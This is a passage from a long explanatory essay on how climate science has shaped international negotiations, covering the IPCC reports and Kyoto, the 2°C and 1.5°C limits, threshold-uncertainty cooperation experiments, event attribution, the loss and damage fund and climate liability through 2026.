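Eight preparatory meetings had failed to produce an agreed text, according to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*, and the conference ran through the night of 10 December before it reached a deal. Industrialized countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, with a target of 7 percent for the United States. Developing countries had no limits. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, two months after the IPCC strengthened its finding of human influence, President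 George W. Bush rejected the protocol because it exempted countries such as China and India and would harm the economy. These reasons matched the Senate's two conditions.

Houghton wrote that if the science had not survived the Madrid meeting, governments would have "faltered" on urgent action such as signing the Kyoto Protocol. This is a more modest claim than the one *Nature* printed above his article. IPCC (2007) makes a similarly modest claim, calling the 1995 report "key input" to the negotiations.

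The sceptical view is that the finding justified a course governments had already chosen, and the chronology mostly supports that view. By November 1995 governments had a mandate, a deadline and a working group, and the small island states had already proposed a 20 percent cut by 2005. Even if the Madrid meeting had collapsed, governments would probably still have held a conference in 1997 and reached some kind of agreement.

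But the IPCC's finding in Madrid may well have helped make the Kyoto targets legally binding, by making it easier for the Clinton administration to accept them. After Berlin, the United States was by far the most important government still undecided about binding targets, and other countries had been hiding behind its opposition. If the IPCC had reported that it still could not detect any human influence, or had failed to agree on a summary at all, Wirth would have found his speech in Geneva much harder to give.

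There is much less evidence that the finding affected the protocol's contents. Governments had decided in Berlin to bind only industrialized countries. They settled the size of the cuts by bargaining, as officials at a round table in Geneva had expected when they called the choice of targets ultimately political. In 1990 the IPCC had calculated that merely holding carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require an immediate cut of more than 60 percent in global emissions.

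## Later IPCC reports and the 2°C and 1.5°C limits

In 2001 the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. By 2021 it was calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Over those two decades, most governments gave up on legally binding emissions targets and agreed that each country would set its own. The reports had more effect on the goals governments announced than on what they promised to do.

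| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" (66 to 90 percent) caused most of the warming since about 1950 | Completed the rules of the Kyoto Protocol without the United States (Marrakesh, 2001) |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (over 90 percent) | Named a 2°C limit and invited voluntary pledges (Copenhagen, 2009) |
| 2013–14 | Human influence "extremely likely" (over 95 percent) to be the dominant cause | Aimed for "well below" 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible, with self-chosen targets (Paris, 2015) |
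| 2018, on 1.5°C | People have caused about 1°C of warming | Failed to agree to "welcome" the report (Katowice, 2018) |
| 2021–23 | "Unequivocal", and responsible for nearly all the warming | Called for a transition away from fossil fuels (Dubai, 2023) |

### Certainty without binding cuts

Doubt about the cause of a problem gives a government a reason to wait, but even without doubt it may be better off continuing. In version (a) of the worked example, each country gains 4 by continuing and loses 3 from the harm its own activity does to it. If scientists are only two-thirds sure that the activity is harmful, the country expects to lose 2, so it comes out 2 ahead by continuing. If they become certain, it expects to lose 3 and is still 1 ahead. Many governments were probably in this position on climate, because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere and most of the damage from one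 country's emissions falls on others.

The 2007 report also found that rich countries would have to emit 25 to 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1990 to reach the strictest of the goals it considered. At a conference in Bali that December, the European Union wanted this range in the text, but the United States did not. They settled on a footnote that cited the relevant pages of the IPCC report without giving the numbers.

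In December 2009 more than a hundred national leaders met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto. On the last day, Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord. It recognized a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and invited countries to list whatever cuts they were willing to make. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg wrote in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that the pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the 2°C goal.

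The main obstacles in Copenhagen were disagreements over which countries should act. The US Senate still wanted developing countries to accept commitments, while China and India argued that rich countries should act first because they had produced most of the past emissions. Both sides could accept everything in the 2007 report without changing their positions.

In Paris in 2015, governments got around this dispute by letting every country choose its own target. Each country must submit a plan and replace it every five years, but has no legal duty to meet its target. Hours before the talks ended, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The stronger word could have meant sending the agreement to the Senate, so the organizers changed it as a technical correction. The IPCC was by then more than 95 percent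 sure that humans were the main cause of recent warming, but the wording on targets still depended on what an American president could accept without a Senate vote.

### How two numbers became limits

Governments promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not define the word. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus had already pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years, though he admitted this was an unsatisfactory way to set a standard. European environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996, and the Group of Eight, a club of large economies, recognized it a few months before the Copenhagen summit.

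Small island states thought 2°C was too high because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. In Copenhagen they got a promise that governments would consider a 1.5°C limit by 2015. The next year, in Cancún, governments formally adopted 2°C and set up a review of whether it was strict enough. Negotiators questioned IPCC authors and other experts from 2013 to 2015. The resulting report concluded that countries should not treat 2°C as a safe "guardrail" and that less warming would be better, though the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

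Seven months later, the Paris Agreement included both limits. The review probably helped to get 1.5°C into the text, since it came first, drew on the latest IPCC report and existed for this purpose. But the island states had been asking for 1.5°C since before Copenhagen, and by the end of the Paris conference more than a hundred countries supported them. Reluctant governments could also agree easily, because the lower limit did not commit any of them to a particular emissions cut.

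The 2013 report also found that warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach zero. The finding meant that a government that wants to stop warming at any level has to aim for net zero, removing as much carbon dioxide as it emits. The Paris Agreement includes a version of this aim for the second half of the century.

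### The 2018 report and the net-zero pledges

Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal in Paris before they had a full assessment of it, and asked the IPCC to produce one. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018, projected that 70 to 90 percent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99 percent at 2°C. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. For 2°C, it would have to reach net zero around 2070.

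That December, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States would only "note" it. All four belonged to the IPCC, which had approved the report's summary two months earlier, although the United States had said then that it did not endorse the findings. The conference decided by consensus, so the four countries' objections blocked the wording. The final decision welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

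The report had more effect in Britain. One week after its publication, the government asked its official climate advisers whether it should tighten its target in light of the findings. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament wrote this into law in June 2019, replacing a target of an 80 percent cut. The timing and the ministers' letter, which cited the IPCC, are strong evidence that the report changed the government's goal. But expected costs had also fallen. The advisers estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2 percent of national income in 2050, the same share Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target.

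EU leaders then endorsed net zero by 2050 in December 2019, China promised carbon neutrality before 2060, and India chose 2070. By the end of 2021, countries with net-zero pledges produced most of the world's emissions. The report helped make "net zero by 2050" the standard promise, but it was not the only cause. Sweden had set a date of 2045 before the report appeared, and the EU had already commissioned its own long-term strategy. Leaders also risk little by making promises for 2050 or 2070.

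### The stocktake in Dubai

Under the Paris Agreement, governments take stock of their collective progress every five years. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, nine months after the last part of the IPCC's sixth assessment was published. In the final text, governments recognized the assessment's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035, from 2019 levels. The text also called on countries to contribute to tripling renewable power and to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". No earlier climate conference had agreed on language about fossil fuels in general.

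Governments accepted the IPCC's figures for global emissions cuts but did not divide the cuts among themselves. Their later national plans for 2035 added up to a cut of far less than 60 percent.

### Where is the edge?

Hurlstone, White and Newell write in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that scientists agree dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are, and that no scientific view makes 2°C the threshold. If catastrophe were known to begin at exactly 2°C, countries would face something like version (d) of the worked example, a coordination game.

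Parts of the climate system probably do have thresholds. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. For the collapse of the Atlantic circulation that warms northern Europe, their range was 1.4 to 8°C. Ice sheets would also take centuries or longer to melt, so the world could cross such a threshold without governments noticing. Countries can limit warming only through their emissions, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount will cause.

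The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) made a similar point in October 2026, writing that going past 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". Each extra fraction of a degree makes irreversible changes more likely, according to the text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). This is a good reason to stop at 1.6°C instead of 1.7°C, but it gives countries no single temperature to coordinate around.

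### Games with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much this matters with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, like cheap emissions cuts, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost money, normally €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

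The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, the students knew the range, and a computerized wheel set the number after they had bought their chips.

| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
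| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the students knew the threshold, they had good reason to cooperate. If all ten bought 15 chips, each spent €6, got €7.50 back and avoided the €15 loss. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save €6 but get 75 cents less back and lose the €15. In the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised.

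When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip past the hundredth reduced the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. With the 5-cent payment included, a €1 chip returned 20 cents to the student who bought it and €2 to the group as a whole. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wanted the others to buy. The students proposed higher targets than in the other games, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than half that many. Only four of the twenty groups passed 100 chips, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

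Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. Suppose a group is buying enough chips to be completely safe, and one student considers buying one fewer. The student would save €1 but give up a 5-cent payment, for a gain of 95 cents. If the threshold is somewhere in a range 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing €15, which costs the student €1.50 on average. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only 75 cents. Cooperation is therefore predicted to fail when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, because the student then gains by buying one fewer.

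The experiment covered 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150. With a known threshold, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups made themselves safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. No group avoided it with a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. With a range of 100 to 200, one group had a 7 percent chance. The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those of 2012 exactly, so the two papers probably share those games. Trust fell along with cooperation. About 80 percent of students kept their pledges when the range was 145 to 155, but only 55 percent did when it was 140 to 160.

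These students made one decision each, while governments meet every year. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 staff and students at the University of Western Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90 percent of whatever they had left if the group paid in too little. Some groups knew they needed a total of $120. The others knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

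In the version published in 2025, Hurlstone and colleagues reported that groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups that stayed uncertain. Narrowing the range to $84–156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with so few groups the increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–132 range paid in enough to be safe, although the average group fell short by less than $2 per person.

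So uncertainty about the threshold does less harm when people can watch one another and adjust. An earlier repeated game by Dannenberg and colleagues had a similar result, with 100 percent against about 42. In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, cited by Hurlstone and colleagues, players cooperated more when they feared a threshold they couldn't locate than when they faced only gradual harm.

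### Students are not governments

Students with €31 at stake may be a poor guide to how finance ministries behave. The students were equals who would all suffer the same loss within the hour, whereas governments differ in wealth and exposure, and most of the harm will fall on people who are too young to vote or not yet born. A known threshold could therefore be less effective among governments than it was in the Magdeburg experiment. But governments can punish one another with tariffs or reward one another with money, which the students could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, because they doubt that science can narrow the uncertainty enough.

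The size of the loss is a more serious problem, because the dividing line depends on it. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the incentives would have favoured cooperation even with a range of 100 to 200. A laboratory can't easily test losses that large, because it can't take money students don't have. For the climate, nobody knows whether the catastrophe would be bad enough to favour cooperation despite the uncertainty about where it begins. The experiments are good evidence that Barrett's model describes how people respond to these incentives, but they don't show which side of the dividing line governments are on.

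In the losing games, the students proposed less than safety required, pledged less than they proposed, and bought less than they pledged. Governments have done much the same in climate talks, naming limits in Copenhagen and Paris and then offering national cuts too small to meet them.

### Climate politics in 2026

The world is about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and UNEP now regards passing 1.5°C as "imminent and unavoidable". Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news article on the agency's latest assessment, reports that even in the best scenario warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling. That would require cutting emissions to 45 percent below 2025 levels by 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep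 those pledges and 2.8°C if they continue with existing policies.

Emissions have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but solar and wind power have also grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. As with CFCs, a cheaper substitute became available around the same time as the scientific evidence, so it is hard to separate their effects.

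American policy has followed elections much more closely than IPCC reports. Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, Donald Trump took the country out, and Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. The second American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The scientific case grew stronger throughout, so weakening evidence cannot explain why the country left twice.

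Trump has now gone further by ordering the government to leave the IPCC, the 1992 climate convention and 64 other bodies. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), gives as its only reason that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States", and contains no argument about climate science. But Trump does reject the science, and told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that climate change was a "con job". The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026).

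The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, made little progress. Dozens of countries objected to its final text because it didn't mention fossil fuels or increase financial help for poorer countries, according to PBS News' *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled* (2026). Governments had named fossil fuels at the Dubai conference three years earlier.

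Governments also disagree about when the next IPCC reports should appear. The second global stocktake ends in late 2028, and many countries want all three main reports, on climate science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions, to be ready for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and cutting emissions published afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A meeting in Addis Ababa in October was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

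There are reasons other than obstruction to want a later date. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so they would have less than three years, and opponents of the faster schedule argue that fitting it to the stocktake would politicize the science. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options from the October talks. Even under the two fastest, only the report on climate science would appear before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, though all three reports would be out before the ministers meet. The dispute over a few months suggests that governments think the reports could affect the negotiations.

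On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a 2027 budget that keeps the IPCC working, but postponed the decision on the report timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, said the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned in April that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026.

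## Event attribution and the loss and damage fund

In November 2022, governments agreed to set up a fund for poor countries hit by climate disasters, more than thirty years after small island states first proposed something like it. The fund has not yet paid anyone. Floods had covered large parts of Pakistan that summer, and scientists had reported that climate change had probably made the rain heavier. Their finding came from event attribution, the science of estimating how much climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a particular weather event. But Pakistan's role in the negotiations and a late European concession explain the agreement better than event attribution does.

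### Estimating two probabilities

The fingerprint studies behind the IPCC's 1995 finding looked for human influence on the global climate over decades. To attribute a single disaster, researchers first have to define it, for example as the wettest five days of the year in a particular province. They then estimate how likely such an event is in today's climate and how likely it would have been without human-caused warming.

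To estimate how likely an event is in today's climate, attribution researchers fit a statistical curve to past weather records, letting the curve shift as the world warms. They then shift the curve back to match a cooler world, because there are no records of the present day without warming. They also run climate models with and without human emissions, discard the models that reproduce the region's weather badly, and combine the remaining models' results with those from the records.

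Suppose a region now has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a flood as bad as the one it has just suffered, and would have had a 1 in 100 chance without human warming. The risk ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5. Over a thousand years, today's climate would bring about 50 such floods, compared with about 10 in the cooler climate. Warming accounts for 40 of the 50, so the attributable fraction is 80 percent.

The flood might have been one of the ten that would have happened anyway, with slightly less rain, so the 80 percent is not warming's share of the water. Confusion about this caused a dispute over the 2010 Russian heatwave, which one team called mainly natural and another blamed mostly on warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right. Warming had added only a small part of the extra heat, but it had roughly tripled the chance of a July that hot, because a small rise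 in the average makes rare extremes much more common.

The risk ratio also depends on how researchers define the event. Averaging temperatures over a whole summer and a large region smooths out local variation, so it usually gives a higher ratio than using one city's hottest afternoon. Researchers who choose the definition after the disaster can therefore influence the result, even unintentionally.

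### Allen's question

In early 2003, while the Thames was flooding near his Oxford home, the physicist Myles Allen asked in *Nature* whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. He suggested that if past emissions had made a flood ten times more likely, and the flood then happened, the emitters could be responsible for 90 percent of the damage.

Liability of this kind could change what a government wants. In version (c) of the worked example, each country gains 1 by continuing, because most of the harm falls on its neighbour. A country that expected to have to pay its neighbour more than 1 for that harm would do better to stop, even if it did not care about the neighbour at all.

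Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Allen published the first major study of a single event in 2004, on the European summer of 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people. The researchers were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot. Doubling the risk matters in court because many civil courts ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, and a risk ratio above 2 means that more than half of the risk (the attributable fraction) is due to human influence.

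That study took more than a year, and by then most politicians had turned to other issues. In the mid-2010s World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that Otto and the Dutch climatologist Geert Jan van Oldenborgh helped found, began publishing results within days or weeks of an event. It has since completed more than a hundred studies. In July 2021, about a week after record heat in western Canada and the north-western United States, it reported that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming.

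The group usually publishes its studies before peer review, although its general methods have been peer-reviewed. It also picks disasters that did a lot of harm, so its studies are not a random sample of weather events. But it does not always blame climate change. UN officials had described hunger in Madagascar in 2021 as a famine caused by climate change, but the group found that warming had played at most a small part in the drought.

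### Thirty years of asking

Island states first proposed compensation for climate losses before event attribution existed. In 1991, while governments were negotiating the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed on the islands' behalf an insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. Rich countries would have funded the pool, with half of the contributions based on the size of their economies and half on their carbon dioxide emissions. Other governments did not accept the proposal.

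Negotiators later called the issue loss and damage, meaning climate harm that countries do not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. In November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, governments set up the Warsaw International Mechanism to share knowledge and coordinate help, but it had no money to give out.

The Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article in 2015, but the United States and other rich countries wanted protection from liability in return. The accompanying decision said that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Governments had thus ruled out using the article for the kind of claims Allen had described, while scientists were getting better at linking particular weather events to climate change. Several island states declared that they had not given up any rights under other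 international law.

At the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, proposed a finance facility for loss and damage. The United States and the European Union refused, and the conference agreed to three years of talks instead.

### The Pakistan floods

In August 2022, Pakistan's southern provinces of Sindh and Balochistan received more than seven times their normal rainfall for the month. The floods killed about 1,700 people and affected 33 million. Pakistan's government and international agencies put the damage and economic losses at about $30 billion.

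World Weather Attribution published its study on 15 September. In the weather records, the heaviest five days of rain in the two provinces were about 75 percent more intense than they would have been in a world 1.2°C cooler. Over 60 days across the whole Indus basin, the increase was about 50 percent. Both estimates were very uncertain because rain there varies so much from year to year.

The models gave less clear results. Many could not simulate the region's monsoon properly, and those that passed the tests mostly showed a much smaller change than the records did. In some models, warming increased the five-day rain by up to 50 percent. The scientists concluded that climate change had probably made the rain heavier, but they could not calculate its overall contribution. This left no reliable risk ratio for Pakistan, which Allen's formula needs. The scientists also pointed to poverty, homes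 built on flood plains and outdated river management.

### What changed at COP27

Two months later, governments met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, for COP27, the convention's 27th conference. Pakistan, the country with the most visible disaster, chaired the G77 and China that year and so spoke for the governments that wanted a fund. The bloc got loss and damage finance onto the formal agenda for the first time, on the understanding that the talks would not involve liability or compensation.

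The European Union had argued that existing institutions could deliver money faster than a new fund. On 17 November, near the end of the conference, its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to accept a fund if it served the most vulnerable countries and more governments, such as China's, could be asked to contribute. He said he had been reluctant because funds take years to set up and fill, but that the developing countries were very attached to the idea. This left the United States nearly alone in its opposition, which it then dropped. According to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, the fund's mandate is to help "particularly vulnerable" developing countries with sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas.

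The Pakistan study came out before Europe changed its position, so it could have contributed. But developing countries had demanded a fund a year before the floods, and politicians were already blaming the climate before the study was published. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken of a "monsoon on steroids" two weeks earlier. Timmermans said he conceded because of what the other side wanted, which fits pressure from a united bloc better than a new belief about rainfall.

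The scale of the harm probably mattered more than the estimate of its cause. A third of Pakistan was reported to be under water (satellite estimates were lower), and photographs of the flooding made it embarrassing to tell Pakistani negotiators that the matter needed more discussion. A decade of earlier attribution studies may still have helped by making it normal for journalists and ministers to connect floods with emissions, though that influence is hard to trace to any one decision. The study's uncertainty did little to weaken the developing countries' case, because they were asking for a fund that did not require anyone to accept blame.

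### A fund without liability

Rich countries have worked hard to avoid any obligation to pay for climate damage. In July 2023 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told a congressional committee that the United States would "under no circumstances" pay climate reparations. Governments opened the loss and damage fund for contributions in Dubai on 30 November that year. They "urged" developed countries to continue providing support and "encouraged" others to do so voluntarily, wording that FRLD's *Status of resources report of the Trustee* (2025) repeats. No government owes a fixed amount, and the United States left the fund's board in March 2025.

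The fund therefore gives a polluter little reason to pollute less. A country's contribution does not rise with its emissions, so in version (c) it would still gain 1 by continuing. The 1991 insurance pool would have tied half of the payments to emissions. The Montreal Protocol's fund instead paid poorer countries to give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The fund's resources are also modest. Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), written for the research and advocacy organization Third World Network, gives the World Bank's figures for 7 July 2026. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) gives the totals for pledges and requests.

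| The fund in mid-2026 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Total pledges | 822 |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | 197 |
| Signed contributions not yet received | 128 |
| Resources available | 474 |
| Set aside for the first projects | 342 |
| Requests from developing countries (176 in total) | 2,800 |

The money set aside for the first projects would cover about 12 percent of the requests. *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from the Fill The Fund campaign, cites research suggesting that losses in developing countries could average about $400 billion a year by 2030. All the pledges would cover about 18 hours of losses at that rate.

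The board postponed four requests that were ready to consider in July 2026, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth $77.4 million in total, as Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role*. It wanted to treat all applicants fairly and asked for a first package that would test different kinds of project. Members from developed countries had wanted a longer delay. The board is due to consider the package on 15–18 December 2026, and payments should begin in 2027. Mattias Söderberg of the Danish charity DanChurchAid told the news agency Ritzau that the fund could then run out immediately, according to B.T.'s *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026).

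A disaster in Nepal tested whether the fund could act faster. On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas set off floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. Nepal estimated its damage and losses at $2.7 billion and asked for $20 million, the most the fund allows for a single project. On 22 October the board held its first emergency meeting and earmarked the money, the first time it had done so for any country, as Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reported. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal for the board to approve. Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill the Fund campaign, said developed countries had insisted that the decision must not set a precedent.

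Scientists found that the mountain had warmed by 2°C since industrialization, and by 3°C in winter, according to B.T. This makes a link to climate change plausible, but it does not measure how much more likely climate change made the avalanche. The board still earmarked the money, after weeks of pressure from poor countries and campaigners. As at COP27, a visible disaster and an organized bloc seem to have been enough without such an estimate.

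At the climate conference in Antalya that November, China and other developing countries wanted the fund to develop a way to pay out quickly. An early draft included a request for the board to consider triggers for rapid payments after an extreme event. Developed countries had argued that the fund needed no new guidance, and the final text mentioned the issue only indirectly. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final text also dropped a sentence about the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

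### Tracing harm to companies

Some researchers have gone back to Allen's original question and tried to identify who should pay. They estimate how much a company's products have warmed the planet, subtract that warming in a model, and recalculate the harm. In April 2025 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin reported in *Nature* that emissions linked to the oil company Chevron had very likely caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

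That September, also in *Nature*, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves since 2000 and 180 large producers of fossil fuels and cement. They found that climate change had made all the heatwaves more likely, and that the producers together accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make some heatwaves possible that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. The number of these heatwaves ranged from 16 to 53, depending on the producer.

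A company's share depends partly on an accounting choice that science cannot settle. Suppose one company caused 2 percent of the warming behind the flood in the earlier example, and each equal step of warming multiplies the flood's probability by the same factor. If researchers remove the company's emissions from today's climate, the yearly probability falls from 5 percent to about 4.84 percent. If they add the same emissions to a climate without human warming, it rises from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent. The company is responsible for 4 percent of the total increase on the first method and less than 1 percent on the second. Anyone seeking payment from the company would also have to explain why the producer should pay for emissions that came mostly from its customers' cars and power stations.

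Courts have begun to hear such claims. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake. In May 2025 a court in Hamm rejected his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1 percent. But the judges accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable under German law. That October, farmers from Sindh told RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials that they planned to sue over the 2022 floods. They will have to rely on an attribution study that could not quantify the human contribution.

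### The world court's opinion

Vanuatu, which had put forward the 1991 proposal, also led a campaign for the International Court of Justice to say what states owe one another on climate change. On 23 July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that states have duties under the climate treaties and general international law, including a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm. A state that breaches these duties may have to end the breach and pay full reparation to the states it has injured.

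To win compensation, an injured state would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the harm. The judges divided this into two questions: whether climate change caused the event or trend, and how far the damage is due to a particular state or group of states. Event attribution can help with the first. The second is closer to the work on companies, but it is harder because the state must also have broken a legal duty, and some of its past emissions may have been lawful.

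The opinion makes it harder for governments to claim that climate damage has nothing to do with liability, but it is advisory. The court can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and China and the United States, the two largest emitters, have not accepted it in general. Their expected liability is still close to zero, so the opinion probably changed their payoffs very little.

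National courts may make more use of the opinion. In January 2026 judges in The Hague drew on it when they ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island. That case was about climate policy, not compensation. At the loss and damage fund, rich countries were behaving much as before. Palmuu reports that a year after the opinion, their board members resisted a text "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging", although governments had already agreed to the stronger word in Dubai. They lost that argument but blocked a proposed pledging event for 2026.

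### Countries with few weather stations

Attribution works best where weather stations have long, continuous records, usually in rich countries. After floods killed more than 500 people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2023, World Weather Attribution could not determine whether climate change had played a part, because it had too little reliable rainfall data. If compensation depended on a risk ratio, Congo would have no claim for these floods, even though Canada would have a strong one for its 2021 heatwave.

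Disaster records have the same gap. In 2020 Luke Harrington and Otto found that the main international disaster database listed only two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths in total. For Europe it listed 83 in the previous forty years, with more than 140,000 deaths. The region has plainly had more than two deadly heatwaves, but hardly anyone was recording them. Studies that start from reported disasters, as Quilcaille's did, therefore leave out many of the most exposed people.

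Even where rainfall records are short, scientists can be fairly confident that warming makes many heavy downpours heavier, because air holds about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming. But for Pakistan, with 1.2°C of warming, that rule suggests an increase of only about 8 percent, far below the 75 percent in the records. More weather stations would help with future disasters, but it will take decades for their records to be long enough to show how rare a flood is.

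## Evidence about which countries are harmed

In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test injured people in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The United States paid Japan $2 million and went on testing. In 1963, after radioactive strontium had turned up in the milk and teeth of American children, the United States signed a treaty that ended its tests in the atmosphere. The contrast suggests that governments respond much more to harm at home than to harm abroad, although the test ban had other causes too. The ozone and climate treaties mostly fit this pattern, but nobody knows reliably how much climate change will cost any one country.

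### Fallout and the test ban

The 1954 test, code-named Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations. In April the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but the United States continued them there until 1958. It paid Japan in January 1955 without accepting legal liability, and rich countries later took the same position on liability for climate damage.

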